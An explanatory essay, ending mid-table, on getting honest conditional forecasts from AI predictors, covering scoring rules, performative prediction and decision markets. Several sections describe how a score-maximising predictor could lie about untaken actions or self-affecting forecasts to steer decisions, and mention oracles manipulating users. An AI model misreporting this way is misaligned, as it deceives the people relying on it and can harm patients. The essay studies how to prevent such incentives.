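# Eliciting honest conditional forecasts from AI systems

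## What is a conditional forecast, and why does AI safety need honest ones?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of each outcome if someone takes a given action. Doctors make such forecasts when they compare treatments, and finance ministries make them when they compare tax plans. AI systems that know more than their users could also make them, and people could use the forecasts to choose what to do or to judge another AI system's proposals. Both uses depend on the system reporting what it actually expects. Since the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and economists have studied reward schemes in which forecasters maximize their expected reward by reporting honestly. Most of that theory also applies to AI systems, but part of it fails when someone acts on the forecast.

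Suppose a hospital has to choose between two treatments, A and B, for a patient with a dangerous infection. It wants to know the patient's chance of recovery under each. If the true chances are 70% under A and 10% under B, a hospital that knew this would give treatment A.

The hospital here is the *principal*, which receives the forecasts, chooses the action and pays for the advice. The person or machine that supplies the forecasts is the *predictor*. The hospital's *decision rule* is how it uses the forecasts to choose a treatment, in this case "give whichever has the higher reported chance of recovery". Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, sets up the problem for AI predictors in these terms, and allows for any finite number of actions and outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the forecast for each action becomes a full probability distribution, and the principal needs preferences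 over distributions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, draw the forecast as a table with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and an expert gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. Each row adds up to one, but the columns need not, since each row describes a different possible future.

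### Scoring rules

The hospital cannot inspect the predictor to check whether its forecast is honest, but it can wait to see whether the patient recovers and reward the predictor accordingly. A *scoring rule* is a formula that calculates this reward from the forecast and the observed outcome. The goal is to find a rule under which a predictor aiming for a high score does best by reporting honestly.

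Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, met this problem in the verification of weather forecasts. Under the schemes then in use, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained, a forecaster could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to penalise the squared error. Write r for the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

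−(r − y)²

and higher is better, with zero the best possible. (Brier added up the squared errors for every outcome class and left off the minus sign, so his own scores run from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for the worst. For a yes-or-no event his figure is twice the one here.)

Suppose the hospital gives treatment A, whose true chance of success is 0.7. A predictor that reports 0.7 earns −0.09 if the patient recovers and −0.49 if not, which averages −0.21. A predictor that reports 0.9 earns −0.01 in the good case and −0.81 in the bad one, and averages −0.25. Exaggeration brings a slightly better score most of the time and a much worse one the rest of the time. In general, if the true chance is p, the average score is

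−p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The first term does not depend on the report. The second is a penalty for departing from p, and it is zero only when r equals p. Overstating or understating p by 20 points adds a penalty of 0.04.

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report maximises the expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Chen and colleagues give a flat payment of $5 as the limiting case of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, since the expert earns the same whatever they report. Other schemes reward dishonest reports. Suppose the hospital paid the predictor in proportion to the probability it had put on whatever then happened. With a true chance of 0.7, an honest report would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a claim of complete certainty would earn 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and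 Estimation*, note that this "linear score" is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

The other widely used rule is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. It too is strictly proper. For treatment A, an honest 0.7 averages −0.61 and an inflated 0.9 averages −0.76. The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. The worst possible Brier score is −1, whereas a predictor that gives zero probability to something that then happens receives a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The choice of rule can therefore change which forecaster scores better. If the true chance is 70% and two poor forecasters say 99% and 40%, the first has a slightly better Brier score on average (−0.29 against −0.30), but the second has a much better logarithmic score (−0.79 against −1.39). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025)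 point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper rules all rank the true distribution best but may rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Developers also use the logarithmic score when they pre-train language models to predict the next piece of text. They fit the model to maximise its average logarithmic score, which is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the most common method in statistics for estimating a distribution. The sign of the score differs between papers, because Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward to maximise, while most recent work, including Waghmare and Ziegel, treats it as a penalty to minimise.

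### Why predictable events pay more

An honest predictor has r = p, so the penalty term drops out and the average Brier score is −p(1 − p), which depends on the event. Honest forecasters therefore score well on near-certain events and badly on coin flips, however skilful they are.

| True chance of the event | Honest Brier score, on average | Honest logarithmic score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
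| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

No scoring rule can both reward honesty and give an honest predictor the same average score for every event. A graph of the Brier score shows why. An honest predictor's average score, plotted against the event's true probability p, is a U-shaped curve with its ends at zero and its bottom at −0.25. The average score for always reporting 0.9 is a straight line that touches the curve at p = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so falsely reporting 0.9 lowers the predictor's average score by 0.04.

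Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some pathological cases, under every strictly proper rule the expected score for an honest report traces a strictly convex curve, one that bends upwards everywhere. Each possible report corresponds to a line that touches the curve at one point. If the curve were straight, the lines would lie on top of it, and a false report would score as well as an honest one. The bend that lowers the expected score of false reports therefore also makes the expected score for honest reports higher on some events than on others.

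If the rule treats recovery and death alike, an honest predictor's average score is lowest when the chance of recovery is 50% and rises as either outcome becomes more certain. A principal can change this by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome. If p is the chance of recovery, a bonus of 1 for recovery changes the honest Brier average from −p(1 − p) to p², which rises as recovery becomes more likely. The predictor's best report for any given treatment stays the same, because the report does not affect the bonus. But the principal now has to specify which outcomes it values, and by how much.

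Some situations yield higher scores than others, but in ordinary forecasting this only makes forecasters harder to compare. A forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally good one on a stormy coast. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, because the difference may reflect how predictable the weather was. Neither forecaster can change this, since neither chooses the climate.

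### Honesty and accuracy

A report is honest if it matches what the predictor believes, and accurate if it is close to the truth. For an AI system, "belief" here means the probability the system would rely on, however the system represents it.

Suppose the predictor believes that treatment A works 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Reporting 0.9 is honest. The predictor expects this report to average −0.09, which is better than it expects from any other report, but the actual average will be −0.25. A predictor with the same belief that reported 0.7 would be dishonest, though accurate by luck. Strict propriety concerns only whether the report matches the belief. A strictly proper score gives a predictor with poor beliefs a poor score and a reason to improve them if it can, but it doesn't supply any information about the infection.

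Avoiding systematic error doesn't make a forecast useful either. Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts from a period when it rained three times. Someone with no ability to tell one day from another could have said "30%" every time. That forecaster would be *calibrated*, because it rained on 30% of the days that got a 30% forecast, and would score −0.21 on the scale used here. The real forecasters, who gave high chances of rain on some days and low ones on others, scored about −0.10. A conditional forecast can fail in the same way. A predictor with no knowledge of either treatment might honestly give both the same base rate of recovery, which wouldn't help the hospital choose between them.

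In machine learning, the same mathematics has a second interpretation that doesn't involve beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as estimation, where one distribution is the model and the other is the source of the data. Strict propriety then implies that, given enough data, the model with the best average score is the true one. This explains why training on a proper score tends to produce accurate predictors, but not what a capable system will do if it has its own estimate and could gain by reporting a different one. A hospital that knows less than the predictor cannot check each forecast against the truth before it acts, so it has to rely on reasons for thinking that the predictor has no motive to mislead.

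### Why AI safety researchers want forecasts

Much of the interest in AI predictors goes back to the idea of an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They worried that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, and that its goals might be flawed. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereign" AIs, which act on their own goals. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, although it looks benign next to the other two. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by using their answers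 to manipulate users. It therefore matters a great deal what an oracle is trying to achieve when it answers.

Prediction is attractive as a goal because people can write it down. The Brier score is a one-line formula, and the outcome y can be observed. Nobody has a comparable formula for human values. A hospital that scores a predictor with a symmetric rule never has to specify that recovery is better than death, and Hudson favours symmetric rules for this reason. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the strongest version of the claim in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they call prediction the easiest "inner alignment" problem they know of. Inner alignment is the task of getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on, rather than another goal that happened to do well in training. They argue that the prediction objective is simple, which is a reason to expect less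 trouble than with other objectives but is far from proof that a given model has learned it. They also stress that a good record on a prediction task does not by itself make a model safe to use, since the model could behave in any way at all on inputs unlike its training data. They assume, too, that the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each answer the best prediction it can and never sacrifices one answer to make later ones easier.

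Conditional forecasts matter because many actions cannot be tried and then undone. Developers train chatbots partly by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. When an AI system acts in the world, people can't compare the results of two actions this way, because only one can be taken. Once a hospital has given a patient treatment A, nobody can find out what treatment B would have done instead. To reward or veto such actions, people will have to rely on predicted outcomes, and Hudson lists feedback in these cases among the likely uses of AI prediction.

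Current proposals also separate prediction from the pursuit of outcomes. One example is Scientist AI, a research programme associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its central component as a powerful predictor with no goals in the world, which forecasts the likely consequences of possible actions and is used to supervise other systems, such as one that proposes to deploy a software patch. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which Bengio co-wrote, gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this type. To do serious damage, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the paper argues that such patterns are rare at the start of training and that nothing in training directly favours them. The proof depends on assumptions about how training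 unfolds and how rare dangerous predictors are. Someone could also still build the predictor into a system that does pursue goals.

### The assumption that fails

Brier could assume that forecasting rain does not cause rain. As Hudson notes, the classical results on proper scoring largely depend on the assumption that a predictor's report affects only its score, not the outcome. Many forecasts violate this assumption; an inflation forecast, for example, can move prices. More generally, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that when someone puts a question to an oracle, the outcome may depend on what that person comes to believe.

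If a forecast influences events only through what its reader does, then a forecast conditional on the reader's action doesn't affect the probability it estimates, but it can still affect which action the reader takes. The chance of recovery under treatment A is 70% whatever the predictor says about it. But the hospital uses the forecasts for both treatments to choose between them, so the predictor's report helps to determine which treatment the patient gets. It therefore also helps to determine which forecast can be checked, because the hospital sees only the result of the treatment it gave.

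Once the hospital has chosen A, the Brier score makes an honest forecast about A the predictor's best policy, but it gives the predictor no incentive to get A chosen. An honest predictor averages −0.21 when the hospital gives A and −0.09 when it gives B, because B's failure is much easier to predict. A predictor that cares only about its score would therefore prefer that the patient receive B, which fails nine times in ten, and it can use its report to steer the hospital toward B.

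## What happens when a forecast can change its own outcome?

A forecast is *performative* if announcing it changes the chance of the event it describes. Hudson credits the term to a 2020 machine-learning paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, and gives the example of crime forecasts, which affect where police send officers and therefore how much crime occurs. Announcing a *self-fulfilling* forecast makes it correct, while announcing a *self-defeating* one makes it incorrect. For example, if drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another one, the jam may never form.

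Election odds could help or hurt the candidate they favour. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, says that a candidate who looks certain to win may lose votes because supporters stay at home or opponents mobilise. The size of any such effect is still unknown, because donors and journalists respond to polls and party data as well as the odds.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for a prediction to be self-fulfilling: someone finds it credible, they act on it, the system they act in responds to such actions, and the predicted outcome occurs as a result. The definition also covers cases where the outcome would have occurred anyway. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from every patient who is forecast to be certain to die. All of these patients die, perhaps including some who would have lived with continued treatment, and the hospital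 can't tell from its records which ones.

### Fixed points and the reward for missing them

Suppose a hospital is raising money for a new wing, and a predictor publishes the chance that the appeal will reach its target. Donors give more readily to an appeal that they expect to succeed. If the predictor announces p, the true chance becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The appeal has a 30% chance of success if the predictor announces 0%, and that chance rises linearly to 80% if it announces 100%. Most announcements therefore make themselves wrong. Announcing 50%, for instance, makes the true chance 55%. Only 60% stays correct, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A forecast that is still correct after its own influence is counted is called a *fixed point*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard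 of honesty. A report is of little use to readers if it no longer matches the predictor's belief once it is public.

An honest predictor would therefore announce 60%, but one that chooses its forecast to get the best Brier score would announce a different number. As before, the average score is the sum of a term that depends on how unpredictable the event is and a penalty for error.

| Announced chance | True chance afterwards | Score from unpredictability | Penalty for error | Average Brier score |
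|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The total is −0.3 + 0.1p, so it is highest when the predictor announces certain success. That forecast is wrong by 20 points, but it scores better than the honest one because it makes the appeal's success more predictable. The gain of 0.08 from predictability outweighs the penalty of 0.04 for inaccuracy. The logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for false certainty makes the lie smaller but does not remove it. The predictor then does best by announcing about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%.

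The hospital might welcome this lie, since it helps to fund the wing, but the score does not depend on what the hospital wants. If the appeal were slightly less popular, so that the true chance was 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point would be 40%, and the predictor would score best by announcing that the appeal is certain to fail. Its average score would again be −0.20 instead of −0.24, and the chance of success would drop to 20%. Hudson similarly worries that rewarding highly capable predictors for accuracy pushes the world toward whatever is easiest to predict, whether or not people want it.

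### When several forecasts are correct, or none is

Social scientists argued for decades over whether a public prediction about people's behaviour could ever be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* traces the doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and the reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, applied a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a yes-or-no event, the argument can be shown on a graph of the true chance against the announced chance, both from 0 to 1, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, and any point where they meet is a correct forecast. If the curve is also always less steep than the diagonal, they meet only once.

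When the outcome responds strongly to the forecast, several different forecasts can each be correct. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they use for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Instructing the AI to be honest doesn't determine which of these it should publish, although the choice may decide whether the bank survives. Scoring the AI with the Brier score doesn't resolve this well either. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn an average of −0.09, but the AI can average about −0.05 by forecasting a run with certainty, even though the chance of a run is then only about 95%.

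*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* locates the danger in this freedom to choose rather than in influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it. It proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if a reader adopted any part of the set and acted on that part, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. If the oracle may report only ranges, then under a mild assumption about how readers react, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly asking for a revised number. If the hospital's appeal would have a 40% chance without a forecast, the oracle would report 40% to 60%. This removes the choice, but rewarding the oracle for honest reports is still a problem because,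 as the paper acknowledges, proper scoring rules are hard to construct for sets.

### How large the misreport can be

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes most research on performative prediction as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data that the models themselves bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues ask which rewards would make a predictor honest. They first show that no strictly proper scoring rule does so in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that probability is the only fixed point (a forecast that is correct once announced), yet the predictor scores better by announcing another. They also show that such situations are the norm. If the influence curve is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside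 reports of complete certainty.

Near a fixed point, a small enough exaggeration improves the forecaster's expected score, because the penalty grows with the square of the error while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. The exception is where predictability has zero slope, which for the Brier score happens only at 50%.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the lie. Let L be the most by which the true chance can move for each unit of change in the announcement. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring report p satisfies

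|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

In the hospital's appeal, L is 0.5 and the predictor announces 1, so the limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20. If donors paid less attention, so that L was 0.2 and the fixed point was still 60%, the predictor would announce about 63% when the true chance was about 61%, an error exactly at the limit. The error can never exceed half of L, so if a forecast can move the outcome by at most two points, the predictor has a reason to misreport by at most one point.

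A principal can shrink the error further by changing the scoring rule. In general, the limit on the error is L times the slope of the honest-score curve, divided by its curvature, so the principal needs a curve that bends sharply compared with how steeply it rises. An exponential curve has this property everywhere, and with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use one to bring the error as close to zero as they like.

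The rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In one example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Every rule with the same guarantee provably has this defect. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict well in one part of the range and badly in another. If several forecasts are correct, the rule also makes the predictor strongly prefer the highest or the lowest of them.

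With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. Every proper scoring rule leaves some error, and when influence is weak, the smallest error a principal can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L. A hospital that wants separate probabilities for full recovery, partial recovery and death can't remove the incentive by redesigning the score.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated predictors that maximise the Brier score to see how large the errors might be in practice. With two outcomes and a forecast that influenced them linearly, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors fell, because a forecast that almost fully determines the outcome is nearly correct whatever its value. For five outcomes, the team generated 1,000 random patterns of influence and obtained results for 948. The distance between the report and the true distribution,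 measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over the five outcomes, averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The error correlated only weakly with the strength of the influence (0.31) and depended more on the position of the fixed point.

In these toy models, forecasts strongly affect outcomes. The team's fitted line implies an average influence of about 0.56, slightly more than in the hospital's appeal. The simulations therefore show that ten-point errors can occur when people respond strongly to a forecast, but they don't estimate how strongly people respond to real forecasts.

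### Forecasts that decide who gets treated

Donors' responses vary gradually with a forecast, but institutions often act on a cut-off. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70% gets them the extra care and lowers their risk to 20%, while any forecast of 70% or below leaves their risk at 90%. In the picture with the diagonal, the curve jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

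Hudson correctly states that the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. At that forecast, the patient gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, so the Brier score averages −(0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7²) = −0.13. A forecast just above 70% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk of death to 20%, and the score averages about −(0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.7²) = −0.41. Higher forecasts score even worse. The predictor therefore chooses the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, which leaves these patients with a 90% risk of death instead of 20%.

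A correct forecast can still do harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical centre that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the therapy for patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

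The centre might not notice the harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose it used to give everyone radiotherapy, and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 30% of the second group survive. If the centre now treats only patients with a forecast above 55%, survival in the second group falls from 50% to 30%, yet the model appears to improve. A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. If the two groups are the same size, this measure rises from about 0.55 to 0.65. If the centre retrained the model on the new data, the model would forecast 30% for the second group. That forecast is a fixed point, and the harm continues as long as the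 centre acts on it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a model with a cut-off replaces a policy of treating everyone or no one, and in their simulations it did not require extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a further danger, using a hypothetical model used to deny a form of mechanical life support to patients whose forecast survival is below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be trying it on them.

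A second theorem from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. A useful model should make its earlier forecasts wrong by improving the outcomes they described. The theorem covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a fixed earlier treatment policy, but it shows that stable calibration is a poor test of whether a forecasting system helps anyone.

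Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion about social events in general. He proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. He defines accuracy by a statistical standard called outcome indistinguishability, which does not require each forecast to be a fixed point. His result is therefore compatible with cases like the intensive-care unit.

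### Why it helps to condition on the action

In both medical examples, a single number estimates the patient's chances and, through the cut-off, also determines the treatment on which those chances depend. A conditional forecast instead gives a separate estimate for each treatment option. The intensive-care unit would receive two figures for the chance of death, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and both would stay correct whatever the unit did. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would see 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without, which would make the benefit of treatment clear.

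Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the condition under which this works. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given an action, if its probability once someone has taken that action is the same whatever the predictor announced. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. (A later section deals with such factors.)

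Their first theorem shows that a principal who knows only which things can influence which, and not the strength or form of those influences, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the action separates the forecast from the outcome in this way. Without that separation, a correct forecast may still exist, as the fixed point of 60% did for the hospital's appeal, but the principal would need to know more about the influences to be sure of it.

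They illustrate the theorem with Covid-19. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one-half, and that an outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it. A forecast above one-half makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no unconditional forecast is correct. Now suppose the predictor instead gives a forecast for each policy, saying that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policy makers choose distancing because its forecast is lower, and no outbreak follows. The forecast for distancing has come true, and the other forecast correctly describes what would have happened without it.

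The example also works when the outcome is uncertain with or without the intervention. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a version in which the chance of an outbreak is 80% without intervention and 25% with it. With the same cut-off of one-half, any unconditional forecast above 50% triggers the intervention, which makes the true chance 25%. Any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no unconditional forecast is correct. The conditional forecasts of 80% and 25% are correct whether or not the intervention happens.

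Conditioning is useful even where an unconditional fixed point exists. Suppose the chance that policy makers in Boeken's version intervened equalled the forecast chance of an outbreak, p. The true chance of an outbreak would then be 0.8 − 0.55p, and the only correct forecast would be about 52%. This figure averages the 80% chance without intervention and the 25% chance with it, weighted by how likely the policy makers are to act, so they can't learn from it what intervention would achieve.

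In practice, it is hard to make sure that the action covers every route by which the forecast has an effect. If a hospital conditions only on the choice between treatments A and B, the forecast can still affect recovery through nurses who read it and pay less attention to patients with a poor outlook, or through patients who read it and lose heart. The hospital can address these effects by keeping the forecast from nurses and patients, or by counting the nurses' attention as part of the action. The limit from Oesterheld and colleagues applies to any performative influence that remains. Once the hospital has settled on A, if the announcement can still move the chance of recovery under A by at most four percentage points, a predictor rewarded by Brier score has reason to misreport that chance by at most two. The limit does not cover the choice of treatment itself, which the predictor can still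 try to influence through its forecast for B.

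## Why would a predictor lie about actions that are not taken, and does random choice cure it?

The hospital's predictor can steer the choice toward treatment B by exaggerating B's chance of recovery or by understating treatment A's. If it exaggerates B's chance, the hospital gives B, sees how the patient does and penalises the false forecast. If it understates A's, the hospital never gives A and so never finds out that the forecast was false. A predictor that reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B therefore gets a higher average score, because B's failures are predictable.

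The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010, using an example that both Hudson and Boeken et al. reuse. In the hospital version, 50% of patients would recover under treatment 1 and 25% under treatment 2, and the hospital gives whichever treatment has the higher forecast.

| Reported chance under treatment 1 | Reported chance under treatment 2 | Treatment the hospital gives | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier score |
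|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.562 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2 | −0.703 | −0.26 |

Reporting 20% for treatment 1 improves the predictor's score under either rule and halves the patient's chance of recovery. Claiming 51% for treatment 2 has the same effect on the patient but doesn't improve the score, because the hospital tests that claim by giving treatment 2. An auditor who compared the predictor's forecasts with the results would not catch the lie about treatment 1, because over many such patients, the predictor would have said 25% for the treatment they received, and a quarter of them would have recovered.

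With two treatments and a score that treats recovery and death alike, the predictor gains by steering toward the worse treatment exactly when the two chances of recovery add up to less than 100%, meaning the patient's prospects are poor overall. The worse treatment's outcome is then easier to predict, because its chance of recovery is further from 50%. If the chances were 80% and 50%, the better treatment would also be the more predictable one, and honest forecasts would earn the predictor a better score.

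### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a principal that always takes the action with the best-looking forecast. A rule is *symmetric* if relabelling the outcomes does not change the rewards. Hudson calls a scheme *quasi-strictly proper* if it leads the principal to its preferred action, makes honesty about that action strictly best, and gives the predictor no reason to lie about the others.

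The reward can't depend on the forecast for the treatment that the hospital doesn't give, except through the choice itself, or the predictor would have a reason to adjust that forecast. An honest predictor's average reward therefore depends only on the chance of recovery under the treatment that the hospital does give. For honesty about that treatment to be strictly best, the curve of average reward against the chance of recovery must bend upwards, as it does for every strictly proper rule. With only two outcomes, symmetry makes the curve equally high at 25% and 75%, so it must be lower at 50%. The predictor therefore gets a higher average reward when the hospital gives a treatment with a 25% chance of recovery than when it gives one with a 50% chance. It can bring this about by lying about the 50% treatment, and the lie isn't penalized because the hospital then doesn't give that treatment.

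Dropping symmetry removes the obstacle. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes the rule that Othman and Sandholm themselves proposed, which is equivalent to the Brier score plus the earlier bonus of 1 for recovery. An honest forecast then scores 0.25 on average when the hospital gives treatment 1 and 0.06 when it gives treatment 2, so the predictor lowers its own score by steering the hospital toward treatment 2. The drawback, as before, is that the hospital must specify which outcomes it values.

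The theorem also depends on the reward for accuracy, since a flat fee is symmetric and gives the predictor no reason to lie. Finally, it assumes that the hospital always follows the forecasts. If the hospital tossed a coin instead, the predictor could not influence the choice, so any strictly proper rule would make it honest, but the hospital would have paid for advice it didn't use.

### Lies in decision markets

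The problem has sources other than predictability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each available action and the organiser cancels the bets on actions it doesn't take. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire one of two software developers. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

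If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because it has not improved the forecast for B. If the trader instead claims that B has only a 60% chance, the manager hires A, and the trader expects a profit of 0.01 on the Brier scale for correcting A's forecast by ten points. The trader steers the manager toward the less predictable developer because it can improve that developer's forecast. The profit is tiny, but the manager ends up with a developer who is ten points less likely to finish on time. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule makes traders reliably honest in a market whose organiser always takes the action with the best forecast.

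### Random choice is not enough by itself

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem that covers any way the principal might turn forecasts into actions. They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and they consider ordinary scoring rules, which compare the outcome with the forecast for the action taken. Under almost every useful rule of this kind, a false forecast of an easily predicted event sometimes gets a better average score than a true forecast of a less predictable one. Under the Brier score, for example, saying 40% about an event with a 25% chance averages −0.21, while an honest forecast of a coin flip averages −0.25. For any rule with this property, the principal could choose actions in some way that lets a predictor score higher by giving a false forecast even for the action taken.

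One of their examples resembles a policy a real hospital might adopt. Suppose treatment 1 is standard, and the hospital switches to treatment 2 only if the forecast for treatment 1 is at most 40% and the forecast for treatment 2 is at least 40%. Honest forecasts of 50% and 25% lead to treatment 1 and an average score of −0.25. A predictor that reports 40% for both gets the hospital to switch and averages −0.21, even though both forecasts are false, including the one the hospital checks.

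The theorem also applies to principals that give every action some chance of being chosen. In a second version of the example, the hospital picks a treatment at random a third of the time and otherwise follows its policy. The average score is then −0.24 for honesty and −0.22 for the lie.

Random choice also does little to make the predictor honest when a hospital simply prefers the treatment with the higher forecast. Suppose the hospital gives that treatment to nine patients in ten and the other treatment to the tenth. The predictor does best by reporting about 27.5% for both treatments, with treatment 2 slightly ahead. This earns an average score of −0.20, compared with −0.24 for honest reports. The random tests make the lie about treatment 1 smaller, but they also give the predictor a reason to misreport treatment 2. For these two treatments, honesty scores better than lying only if the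 hospital gives the treatment with the lower forecast to more than 38% of its patients.

### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

The remedy that Chen and colleagues found is to correct the score for how likely the action was. The principal gives every action some chance and, after seeing the outcome, divides the ordinary score by the chance of the action that it took. Let d₁ and d₂ be the chances of the two treatments, and let S₁ and S₂ be the average scores that the two forecasts would earn if the hospital tested them. The expected reward is

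d₁ × (S₁ / d₁) + d₂ × (S₂ / d₂) = S₁ + S₂

Because the chances cancel out, the predictor expects the same reward as if the hospital could test both treatments on the same patient, so it gains nothing by changing which treatment the hospital is likely to give. Each treatment's part of the expected reward is largest when the predictor forecasts honestly for that treatment.

Suppose the hospital gives the better-looking treatment to 99 patients in 100 and uses the logarithmic score. The predictor reports an honest 25% for treatment 2 in both cases.

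| Report for treatment 1 | Usual treatment | Part of reward from treatment 1 | Part of reward from treatment 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.562 | −1.255 |
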